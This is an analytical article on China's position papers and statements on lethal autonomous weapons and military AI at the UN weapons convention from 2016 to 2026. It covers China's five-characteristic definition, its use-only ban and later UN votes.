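# China's position papers on lethal autonomous weapons and military AI at the UN weapons convention, 2018–2021

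## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and China's first position, to 2017

Lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, are weapons that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. This description is rough because states have not agreed on a definition. They have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Two of China's papers for the talks have drawn particular attention. In the first, from April 2018, China defined LAWS by five characteristics, and days later its delegation called for a ban on using such weapons but not on developing or producing them. The second, from December 2021, concerns military AI in general, and China (2022) described it as a set of proposals on AI security governance.

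The call for a ban made China the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to support one. It was still the only one at the end of 2018, according to Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*. China was also building military AI. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Elsa Kania (2018) pointed out that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of the announcement, 13 April 2018. Kania saw a degree of strategic ambiguity in China's stance, meaning the deliberate use of an unclear position to preserve a state's freedom of action. But China had first asked for a binding agreement on LAWS in December 2016, taking a 1995 ban on blinding lasers as its model.

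### How the treaty makes rules

The CCW dates from 1980. Its main text covers technical matters such as entry into force and amendment, while five separate protocols contain the bans and restrictions. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it and takes effect six months after twenty states have done so, a rule the parties recalled in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

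This structure lets states add a rule on a new weapon without reopening the rest of the treaty. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, thought it made a protocol on LAWS possible. The subject had first come up at the UN as a human rights question. Kane pressed member states to move it to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where sixteen countries supported taking it up under the CCW.

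The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses LAWS and writes reports, but it cannot adopt a treaty. Unlike other UN groups with that title, it is open to every interested state. The annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties (the states that have joined the CCW) receives the group's report and decides whether the group continues, for how many days and with what task. The Review Conference, normally held every five years, ranks above both. There the parties examine the whole treaty, consider proposals for new protocols and can set new mandates. The Fifth Review Conference created the GGE in December 2016, after three years of informal expert meetings, and gave it ten days for 2017. Money was short that year, and the group met only once, in November.

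All of these bodies decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can stop a decision. Boulanin and colleagues record, for example, that at the annual meeting of November 2018 Russia insisted on cutting the group's time for the following year from ten days to seven. The rule still applied at the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, where a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused the word "negotiate" until the conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of undecided legal force (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The treaty's 128 parties will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*). The consensus rule also lets a state call for a protocol with little risk of being bound by one, so long as another state is sure to block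 it.

### Autonomy, human control and the law of war

The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) set out the US Defense Department's definition for the GGE. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Suppose a soldier sends a small armed drone over a road to destroy tanks. If the soldier picks out a tank on the camera picture and steers the drone into it, the drone is remotely controlled. If the soldier picks the tank but the drone steers itself, the department calls the drone semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. If the drone searches the road and strikes whatever its sensors match to a tank, it counts as autonomous, even if the soldier can call it off.

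International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all three versions. Its duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects, so the drone must not hit a bus. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A tank on an empty road may be a lawful target at noon and an unlawful one an hour later, when it is beside a crowded clinic. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and calling off the strike if the facts change. Sensors may come to distinguish tanks from buses well, since this is largely a matter of recognition. Weighing the destruction of a tank against harm to the people in the clinic requires a different kind of judgement, which the soldier using the autonomous drone has to make in advance, for a whole stretch of road and a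 period of time.

The dispute over human control, meaning people's ability to direct, supervise or stop a weapon, arises from this. According to *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), every state that took part in the GGE's first session accepted that some human control was necessary. They disagreed over how much. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. Its briefing note *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018) describes this as predictable technology, a user with the relevant information, and the chance of timely human intervention. US delegates preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" and denied that one fixed level could suit every weapon.

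A ban covers only the weapons that fit its definition, so the argument over the definition is largely an argument over the ban. If LAWS are defined as weapons that select targets without a person, they include a drone that searches for its own targets. But the same drone would fall outside the ban if the definition also required that a weapon be impossible to stop and the maker fitted an abort button. American officials wrote in their 2017 paper that legal definitions often determine the scope of a legal rule, so they opposed drafting even a working definition meant to describe weapons that states should ban.

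Other governments also chose their definitions carefully. France, Germany and Russia wanted the definition to cover only future systems, while Brazil and Egypt refused to exclude existing ones. Russia also objected to any mention of targeting, arguing that machines already do it better than people and that it was not sure it wanted to give the task back to people. Israel thought it was too early to define the weapons, and Britain thought it was too early to ban them without a definition. Acheson observed that these two positions together create a catch-22 in a forum that requires consensus.

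### The ban on blinding lasers

China chose as its precedent the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which the CCW's first Review Conference adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995. Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It protects the naked eye and the eye behind glasses or contact lenses, but not magnifying optics as such. It also forbids states to transfer the weapons to anyone. Armies may still use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring range, but must take feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people. Article 3 exempts blindness that is a side effect of such legitimate use.

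No article of the protocol prohibits developing or producing blinding laser weapons. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Louise Doswald-Beck's (1996) history of the negotiations, shows that the omission was deliberate. An early draft included a production ban in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. Ten states wanted to keep the ban. Four opposed it, arguing that it would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The chairman also thought a production ban would need intrusive inspections. The ban on transfer survived because Austria stressed the danger that a party might sell the weapon to a state outside the protocol, which could then use it.

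China had a direct interest in the outcome because a Chinese company, Norinco, had offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia in the spring of 1995. The sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy combatants among the main applications. Until the conference opened, nobody knew whether China would support a protocol. Its representative then declared China ready to negotiate, and the delegation later opposed a German draft as too weak because it prohibited only *ordering* the use of lasers to blind, so a soldier could still blind people on his own initiative. The United States, which had a rifle-mounted laser close to production, had opposed any protocol until the Pentagon changed its policy three weeks before the conference. Much of the wording of Article 1 came from the new policy.

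Doswald-Beck called the protocol on blinding lasers the first prohibition of a weapon before its use on the battlefield since the 1868 declaration against small exploding bullets. In December 2016 the CCW's parties welcomed the continued absence of any confirmed use of blinding lasers. Supporters of a ban on LAWS have based several arguments on the protocol. In 2017 Egypt noted that states had negotiated on lasers without first agreeing on a definition, and Algeria noted that the protocol had not harmed the civilian laser industry.

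The analogy is weak, though, because negotiators could identify a blinding laser by its intended effect on the human eye, while autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can add to many different weapons, often in software. It also has civilian uses. Sweden raised part of this problem at the GGE when it warned that the technology's dual-use nature makes a technical definition difficult.

### China's paper of December 2016

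China set out its position in four points in the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). It treated the definition and scope of LAWS as the precondition for discussing anything else. It wanted states first to agree on levels of autonomy and how to determine them, and to separate autonomy from automation and remote control. It also called for a strict definition of the human role, and dismissed as vague both the American term "human judgement" and the campaigners' term "meaningful human control". Finally, it wanted to distinguish offensive from defensive uses and lethal from non-lethal ones. Each distinction could be used to keep some systems out of a future protocol, but China did not state where it would draw the lines, and it proposed no definition of its own.

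China accepted that humanitarian law applies in principle to the use of LAWS but questioned whether the weapons could comply with it. It doubted their capacity for distinction, said they could not make proportionate decisions, and expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable. Many governments think it is enough for each state to review the legality of new weapons for itself. China agreed that these national reviews help but objected that they vary between states and that their findings are not binding. It therefore saw a gap in the law and, to fill it, supported a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers, which would cover "issues related to the use of LAWS".

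This wording is looser than a call for a ban, because "issues related to the use" could mean restrictions as easily as a prohibition. Only the comparison with lasers suggests a prohibition, and it also suggests that production would be exempt, since the laser protocol does not ban production. China warned that developing and using LAWS would make war cheaper and more frequent, but it did not ask for a rule on development. It also noted that the weapons suit missions under nuclear, biological or chemical threat. It asked states to be cautious in using them until a solution was found, but did not ask for a moratorium.

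The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) that China had for the first time seen a need for a new international instrument. But it did not add China to its list of governments in favour of a ban, which then had nineteen members.

China's delegates spoke more forcefully at the GGE's first session in November 2017. They argued that LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law must be prohibited. They urged states to seek "fundamental solutions" instead of "interim placebos" and not to build the fence after the sheep have been eaten. They described a future in which fearless machines replace soldiers and governments face less pressure at home against going to war. They also insisted that the work stay in the CCW, because a treaty without the "major players" would be meaningless. That argument is reasonable as a point about effectiveness,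 since a ban that the leading military powers ignore would restrain few of the armies most able to build LAWS. But it also made any protocol depend on the United States and Russia.

### Other states before April 2018

The United States and Russia both opposed a ban. The United States supported neither a treaty nor a non-binding political declaration, held that the law of war already regulates every weapon, and pointed to possible benefits of autonomy such as fewer civilian casualties. Russia asked for "little steps". In a working paper dated 4 April 2018, Russia (2018) cautioned against hasty decisions on a definition and added that attitudes to a technology change as people gain experience with it. The United States had made nearly the same argument to the group five months earlier. Britain and Israel also opposed a ban. France and Germany considered a ban premature and proposed a political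 declaration, which interested some other governments as a compromise.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, took the other side. Its March 2018 paper called for a binding instrument with both "prohibitions and regulations", wording that leaves room for some autonomous weapons to remain lawful under conditions. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), the campaign's account of the April session, treats such group statements separately from national endorsements of a ban. Twenty-two states had endorsed a ban by March 2018, beginning with Pakistan in May 2013 and including Brazil, Egypt and Mexico.

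Observers differed on whether China belonged with them. In November 2017 Acheson had named it among the states reiterating their support for a legally binding ban, but the campaign's March 2018 list did not include China or any other permanent member of the Security Council.

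## The April 2018 paper: five characteristics and a ban on use

The GGE met again from 9 to 13 April 2018, and China supplied the definition that its 2016 paper had lacked. Its new document, listed as "Position Paper" in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), described LAWS as fully autonomous lethal weapons and gave five characteristics for recognising them. The delegation called for a ban on the last day of the session, but the paper did not propose one. The wording of the call that observers recorded does not mention the five characteristics, so the scope of the ban depends on whether the paper's definition also applies to the call.

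### The five characteristics

The first characteristic is lethality, which the text reproduced in *China's position on autonomous weapons* defines as a payload sufficient to kill. A robot that only jams radars would fall outside the definition, however autonomous it was. Pytlak (2018), in *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 3*, a newsletter that followed the session, recorded that Switzerland, Ireland, Austria, Sweden and Canada had begun to find the word "lethal" unhelpful or even a problem. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) preferred to speak of the use of force, which it considered more consistent with existing law.

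China defined autonomy, in the passage that Kania quotes, as the absence of "human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a ...". Under this definition, if a pilot steers a drone to the edge of a town and then lets it choose and kill its own targets, the drone is not autonomous, because a person controlled part of the task. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018) notes that a semi-autonomous machine can be highly autonomous in its critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets, while a highly autonomous machine may have no autonomy in them. It is also unclear when a task begins. If it begins with the order to launch, hardly any weapon could qualify as autonomous, since a person nearly always gives that order.

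China used "impossibility of termination" to mean that "once started there is no way to terminate the device". It used "indiscriminate effect" to mean that the device would "execute the task of killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". Such a device would be worse than one that makes mistakes. A drone that mistakes one bus in ten for a tank is dangerous and probably unlawful to use near a road, but it still searches for tanks, so it does not attack regardless of target.

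The last characteristic, evolution, refers to a device that learns from its surroundings and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations". Delegates discussed whether a machine that learns in the field might redefine its own targets, and one question to the expert panel was whether such a weapon would need a new legal review each time an army used it. Without a new review, an army could use a weapon that behaves differently from the one its lawyers approved.

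Requiring evolution, however, leaves many systems outside the definition. Engineers can train targeting software on data beforehand and then freeze it, so that it learns nothing in the field. Such software would lack the fifth characteristic no matter how capable it was. In *Short ICRAC Statement at the April 2018 CCW GGE*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warned delegates against chasing definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI". His committee wanted them to look at human control instead.

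### The definition as a test

Whether a weapon is covered depends on whether it must have all five characteristics or only one. The table applies both readings to four kinds of weapon. It assumes that the anti-personnel mine is a simple one with no self-destruct mechanism, that the drone's operator watches it throughout, and that the missile searches for a particular type of target.

| Weapon | Characteristics it has | If all five are required | If one is enough |
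|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect | Not LAWS | LAWS |
| Drone with an abort command | Lethality | Not LAWS | LAWS |
| Missile that cannot be recalled but selects its targets | Lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination | Not LAWS | LAWS |
| Learning system with no off switch | Lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, evolution | Not LAWS, unless it also attacks regardless of target | LAWS |

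If one characteristic were enough, the definition would cover any lethal weapon, including a rifle. Requiring lethality plus one of the other four would still cover an artillery shell, because a gunner cannot stop it in flight. China is very unlikely to have intended a definition this broad.

The evidence on the 2018 wording suggests that a weapon had to have all five characteristics to meet China's definition. Pytlak recorded China's view that any definition ought to include the five, and Kania understood that a weapon lacking even one, such as a weapon with a failsafe, would fall outside it. Neither quotes a sentence that states this rule explicitly. China referred expressly to weapons with "all of the five" only in a later working paper, China (2022), which also introduced the list with "should include but not limited to". If China understood the list that way in 2018, the five are a minimum,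 and any further characteristic would narrow the category more.

On this reading, the landmine falls outside the definition because it cannot learn, even though it kills whoever steps on it and nobody can call it off. The learning system comes closest to meeting the definition, but to meet it fully, it would have to kill without regard to whom or what it was killing. It is hard to see why an army would order such a weapon.

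Using a device of this kind is also already unlawful, because the duty of distinction prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. States are supposed to check for this before a weapon enters service. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) repeats that they must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". A weapon that attacks regardless of target would be prohibited in all circumstances. A protocol would state the prohibition explicitly and might add a ban on transfer, but it would not stop an army from using any weapon that it may lawfully use today.

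A manufacturer could also take a weapon outside the definition by adding a stop button. The quoted text does not require anyone to watch the weapon, the radio link to survive jamming, or the operator to have time to react. Delegates discussed close-in defence systems, which engage incoming targets by themselves so quickly that a person can switch the system off but can seldom judge a single shot. Switzerland argued that states should not exclude a weapon merely because it has an off switch. The chair's summary put the stop button among the questions the group could leave for later.

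China's criterion still has some merit. A working abort command would let a soldier call off a strike on a tank that has moved next to a crowded clinic, provided the soldier could see the clinic. If a ban pushed designers to build in such commands, civilians would be somewhat safer. But the ability to stop a weapon is only one part of controlling it. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the same session that some states add "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to "human control" so that the control is not illusory.

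### The rest of the paper

China repeated its doubt that LAWS could distinguish soldiers from civilians. It called on all countries to exercise precaution and in particular to refrain from "any indiscriminate use against civilians". This appeal is hard to reconcile with China's definition, under which LAWS kill regardless of target. Every use of such weapons would be indiscriminate, so there would be no reason to single out one kind of use. China also recommended human-machine interaction to prevent indiscriminate killing caused by "breakaway from human control", although a weapon that meets its definition is never under human control while carrying out its task. In both passages China seems to have had in mind a wider class of weapons than the one it had defined. The phrase about breakaway reappears almost word for word in the chair's summary, followed by a remark that "meaningful human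 control" and "human judgment" need further clarification, a complaint China had made in 2016.

China was more reserved about the law than in December 2016, when it had supported a binding protocol. According to Kania, it now asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" to LAWS. Both governments that think existing law is sufficient and those that want a treaty could accept that wording.

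China also stressed the importance of AI for development and rejected any "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" that might impede the technology. Pytlak (2018), in *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*, noted that several other states did not want the talks to curtail civilian uses of AI, and that South Korea and India linked the technology to the UN's development goals. The group's final report accordingly includes a possible guiding principle that measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses. China's wording goes further because it protects "AI technology" as a whole, not only its peaceful uses.

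### The statement of 13 April

The group discussed policy options on the last day. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) told the meeting that China had said that morning, for the first time, that it wanted to negotiate and conclude a CCW protocol prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons. When the campaigners asked about the scope of the ban, the Chinese delegation confirmed that its call was "limited to use only".

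Kania quotes China's aim as a ban on "the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Alone, this phrase could cover any weapon that carries out a lethal task without a person, including the missile in the table. But China had just told the same delegates that it understood LAWS as fully autonomous weapons with five characteristics. It is more natural to read the ban as using that definition, which would leave the missile lawful. The recorded statement does not settle which of these two very different bans China meant.

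The campaign welcomed the announcement and added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week with Austria, Colombia and Djibouti. Wareham's report on the session lists China with an asterisk. According to the footnote, China wants to ban only the use of these weapons and would leave their development and production lawful. The same asterisk appears in a longer list of 32 states that wanted new international law. The campaign sought a ban on development, production and use, so China had accepted only one of its three demands. Listing China was defensible because a ban on use is a ban, but citing the figure of 26 without the footnote overstates China's support.

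The proposal had poor prospects in a body that works by consensus. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States explicitly rejected negotiations on new law during the session, and about two dozen mostly European states saw no need for new law at that time. There is little sign that China pressed the matter in the following months. For the August session, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, while Reaching Critical Will's list of documents shows no Chinese paper. The final report for 2018 describes the options that states had put forward, including an instrument with "prohibitions and regulations" and one to ensure human control over critical functions, but it does not mention a ban on use alone.

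### What a ban on use permits

A use-only ban would leave an army free to design fully autonomous weapons, test them, build them in large numbers and train units to operate them. It could also sell them, unless the protocol prohibited transfer as the one on blinding lasers does. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 likewise banned only the use of poison gas in war, and several of its parties kept large stocks for decades, until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned production and possession as well.

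A ban on use alone would leave possession legal, so inspectors would have almost nothing to check before a war. They might not even be able to tell whether stored weapons were autonomous. One of the descriptions that delegates offered in April was a system "able to switch to autonomous mode". For example, a drone might need its operator to confirm each target until a software update removed that requirement. An army could install the update on the day the fighting starts, without changing the airframe, sensors or warhead. To meet China's definition, the update would also have to remove the abort command, which may be no harder.

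Proof would be difficult even after an attack, because the wreckage of a drone and the damage to a building do not show whether a person approved the strike, and the attacker holds the computer records. Delegates discussed qualities such as "record-ability" and "audit-ability", which would help an investigator if states agreed to build them in and hand over the data.

A wider ban would still be difficult. A ban on development would face the same software problem in peacetime and would require inspections of laboratories, some of them civilian. Negotiators gave up a production ban on blinding lasers in 1995 for much the same reason. A use-only rule avoids inspections that nobody will accept, but it leaves governments free to build the weapons before a war. A government that expects its rivals to build fully autonomous weapons has a strong reason to build its own, and the rule then has to hold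 during a conflict in which both sides have them ready.

### Rival definitions in 2018

Other states also favoured a narrow definition of LAWS. Bulgaria, Italy and Kazakhstan wanted the talks to concentrate on fully autonomous weapons, and France and Britain held that LAWS did not yet exist. Belgium came closest to China's list, with total autonomy in lethal decisions, some role for a stop button and a concern about unpredictable machines. But Belgium also included weapons in which the division of authority between person and machine is unclear, and these would not meet China's requirement of no human control at all. China's definition differed from the others by combining full autonomy with indiscriminate effect and the lack of any way to stop the weapon.

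Russia's position left a similarly small category, although its defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapons system is broad: unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that performs military or support tasks by remote control, autonomously or by a combination of the two. Russia wanted the GGE to leave out existing highly autonomous systems, and it opposed any discussion of drones there. The ministry's definitions do not apply to mines. Of the four weapons in the table, only the learning system might remain, as a future machine with "advanced" artificial intelligence. Russia did not require that such a system lack an off switch. An exclusion for existing systems also covers more weapons over time, as armies adopt new ones.

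Definitions based on human control cover many more weapons. The ICRC's definition, which Lawfare quoted shortly before the session, includes any weapon that can select and attack targets "without human intervention". The missile and the learning system meet this test. So does the drone if it selects and strikes targets unaided, because it has still selected the target even if a person could abort the strike. Pakistan similarly counted any system that can kill without human input. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked whether people have meaningful control over the critical functions of identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them. That test might also cover a weapon whose operator approves targets too quickly to assess them.

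The standard objection to defining these weapons by human control is that nobody has fixed how much control is enough. Russia doubted that anyone could develop criteria for "significant" human control, and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. China's list has a similar problem despite looking more precise, because a court would struggle just as much to decide when a machine has exceeded "human expectations". Definitions based on control at least focus on the choice of target, to which the duties in the law of war apply.

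The final report for 2018, which the group had to adopt by consensus, leans towards human control without choosing a definition of LAWS. It says that purely technical characteristics may not be enough to identify LAWS and that self-learning and self-evolution need further study. It also says that a focus on "the human element in the use of force" is necessary in the context of the CCW.

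## The December 2021 paper on military AI and China's position since

China presented its paper on military AI on 13 December 2021, the day the CCW's Sixth Review Conference opened in Geneva. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called the paper the country's first proposal for regulating military uses of AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. The South China Morning Post reported that Li also urged countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons.

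The conference gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2022 and asked it to consider proposals and work out "possible measures" on LAWS by consensus, taking the CCW's existing protocols as one example. It did not open negotiations on a protocol. The measures could have included a ban like the one on blinding lasers or a voluntary code. China's paper favoured neither, because it dealt with military AI as a whole.

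### The eight headings

*Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is under a thousand words long. After a preamble, China makes its requests under eight headings. Few of the requests are concrete enough for another government to check whether a state has met them.

Under *strategic security*, China asked states, especially major ones, to develop and use military AI prudently, not to seek "absolute military advantage", and to avoid miscalculation and escalation. Under *military policies*, it accepted that countries will keep developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence, but said they must never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. Both headings concern intentions, and China offered no test for telling a defensive weapon from a bid for absolute advantage. A government can therefore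 call its own drone swarm defensive and treat a rival's as a bid for advantage.

The requests on *law and ethics* mostly restate existing duties. States should reduce collateral casualties, prevent misuse and ensure that new weapons comply with humanitarian law. They should also observe "national or regional ethical norms", which lets each country or region define those norms.

China was most specific under *technological security*. It wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that states must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. An inspector could test whether a weapon can be suspended by ordering it to stop on a firing range. Human control is harder to test because China did not explain whether a person must approve each target or only be able to intervene. China also wanted states to protect AI data and restrict the military use of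 that data.

For *research and development*, China asked for self-restraint, interaction between people and machines throughout a weapon's life, training for operators, and accountability rules under which a human always bears final responsibility. A state could document its training and accountability rules but could hardly document self-restraint, because China named no technology or line of research that anyone should give up.

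Under *Risk management and control*, China proposed "tiered and categorized regulation", which presumably means stricter rules for more dangerous uses. Software that schedules lorry repairs might go in a low tier and software that selects targets in a high one. But China did not propose specific tiers or suggest who should assign systems to them. China also asked states to avoid the premature use of technologies with serious consequences and to limit the risk of proliferation.

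The last two headings deal with diplomacy. Under *rules-making*, China wanted states to consult one another, companies and researchers, and to build a "universal international regime" based on broad consensus. Under *international cooperation*, it asked developed countries to help developing ones govern AI, and it opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and man-made barriers in science and technology. It named no country, though the United States was then restricting sales of advanced technology to Chinese companies. China's opposition to barriers is in tension with its request to limit proliferation. An export control on software that can steer a drone to a target slows the spread of a weapon, but it also restricts a technology with civilian uses.

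### Changes from the 2018 position

The paper does not name LAWS or use the word "autonomous". It does not repeat the five characteristics, ask for a ban on any weapon or mention the protocol on blinding lasers. The lack of such a request does not prove that China had dropped its call for a ban, because the paper covers a wider subject and China called for a ban again in its next submission.

The 2021 paper's wider subject, military AI, includes systems that the 2018 definition did not cover. For example, an army might use software to rank possible targets for an officer, who then orders the strikes. This is a military application of AI, although the software does not meet the 2018 criterion of lethality because it carries no payload. The appeals for prudence, accountability and training therefore apply to it, but the demand for human control may not, because China limited that demand to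 "relevant weapon systems" and ranking software is arguably not a weapon.

In 2018 China listed the absence of human control as one of five characteristics of the weapons it wanted to ban. In 2021 it said that all relevant weapons must be under human control. Read literally, the 2021 requirement is much stricter, because a missile that nobody controls after launch would violate it even if the missile attacks only tanks and never learns. But China put this requirement in a list of non-binding appeals, whereas it had proposed the narrower 2018 ban as a treaty. It also left "human control" undefined, although it had dismissed "meaningful human control" as too vague five years earlier.

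The request for self-restraint in research goes further than the ban China's delegation described in 2018, which covered only use. It does not contradict that ban, because development would stay lawful and each government would decide for itself how far to hold back.

### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China combined the two texts in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for the GGE's July 2022 session. It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The five characteristics from 2018 now describe the unacceptable category. Most of China's proposals for the acceptable category come from the 2021 paper, including human control, the ability to suspend a weapon at any time, tiered regulation and self-restraint in research.

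This changed the role of the five characteristics. In 2018 China used them to define LAWS, so a weapon that lacked one of them fell outside the talks. In 2022 China asked the GGE to focus on any autonomous platform with a lethal payload and left the definition of LAWS open. A drone with an abort command would therefore fall within the talks as a candidate for regulation.

For weapons with all five characteristics, China suggested that states "could consider" following the example of the laser protocol and working towards a legal instrument to prohibit them. It did not repeat that the prohibition should cover only use, although the comparison with lasers implies this. China also asked for more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution, in effect conceding that these two of its five tests were not yet precise enough to apply.

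For China, an acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous but had to remain under human control. People had to be able to suspend it at any time, and it had to comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. China wanted the rules for such weapons to take account of the battlefield and the weapon's features, and it left each country to decide on the measures and how to enforce them. It argued against broader limits on the grounds that autonomy in some steps of an attack, such as observation, need not make the attack indiscriminate, and that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence.

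The two categories do not cover every weapon. A missile that searches for one model of tank and cannot be recalled is not unacceptable, because it discriminates between targets and does not learn, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China did not explain how such a weapon should be treated. If states may use any weapon outside the unacceptable category, the proposal allows the missile and its condition of human control means little. If states may use only weapons in the acceptable category, the proposal would forbid far more weapons than the five characteristics suggest.

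Jamming makes the problem more common. A drone with an abort command is acceptable as long as the command gets through, but an enemy will try to jam the link, and if the jamming succeeds, nobody can suspend the drone. The 2021 wording was easier to satisfy because it required only "efforts" to ensure that people could suspend a weapon.

### Votes and statements, 2023–2025

Governments also began to discuss military AI outside the CCW. China joined other governments in a general call to action at the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain, in The Hague in February 2023. It declined to endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" from the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Neither document was legally binding, so objections to a premature treaty cannot explain the refusal.

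The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, even if a few states object. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has adopted one on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and China abstained on at least three of the four. The first asked the Secretary-General to report on the views of governments and others. It passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia and India voted against it, while China abstained along with Iran, Israel and North Korea.

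The 2024 resolution passed by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and set up talks in New York open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). Shortly before the vote, China had told the committee that the CCW was the most appropriate forum for LAWS (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, 2024). It supported a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" and hoped for early agreement on definition, characterisation and scope. In December 2016 China had also wanted agreement on definitions first, but it had not made a treaty depend on unspecified conditions.

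In April 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered a General Assembly request for views on military AI with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). Much of the document restates the 2021 paper, including the demand that relevant weapons be under human control. It adds a proposal for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, which would give tiered regulation a basis. It does not repeat that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time, and it does not mention LAWS or a treaty. As before, it calls for each country to set up its own rules according to its national conditions.

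China returned to the treaty that October. The *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) backed negotiations on a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", once states agreed on "working characterisations" and on the scope of regulation. This is slightly less demanding than the 2024 wording, because states can adopt a working characterisation for the talks without settling a definition. China did not say who would judge whether the conditions were mature.

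A week later the First Committee adopted a resolution asking the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Gerald Mako noted in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the United States and Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained. He also found that China kept its five-part threshold for prohibited weapons unchanged in the GGE through 2025.

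China's *Working paper* (2025) for that November's CCW meeting was more general and did not mention a binding instrument on LAWS. China supported the GGE continuing its work under the existing mandate, hoped for substantive progress "as soon as possible" and promised to support preparations for the Seventh Review Conference. Delegations had little chance to ask about the omission because, according to Reaching Critical Will, the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

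### The GGE's draft elements

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the GGE to agree on the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair presented successive drafts, known as the rolling text. Governments that wanted a treaty began to treat the draft as a basis for negotiation. By September 2026, 76 states had taken this position, 70 of them parties to the CCW, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). China's statements of 2024 and 2025 only welcomed the group's progress. Automated Decision Research did not name China among the delegations that spoke most often at the March 2026 session.

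Chinese officials repeated the demand for human control elsewhere. That month a journalist asked Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, about reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang replied that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, as reported in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

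The chair of the GGE told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the group characterised LAWS as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. It excluded weapons for which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and time.

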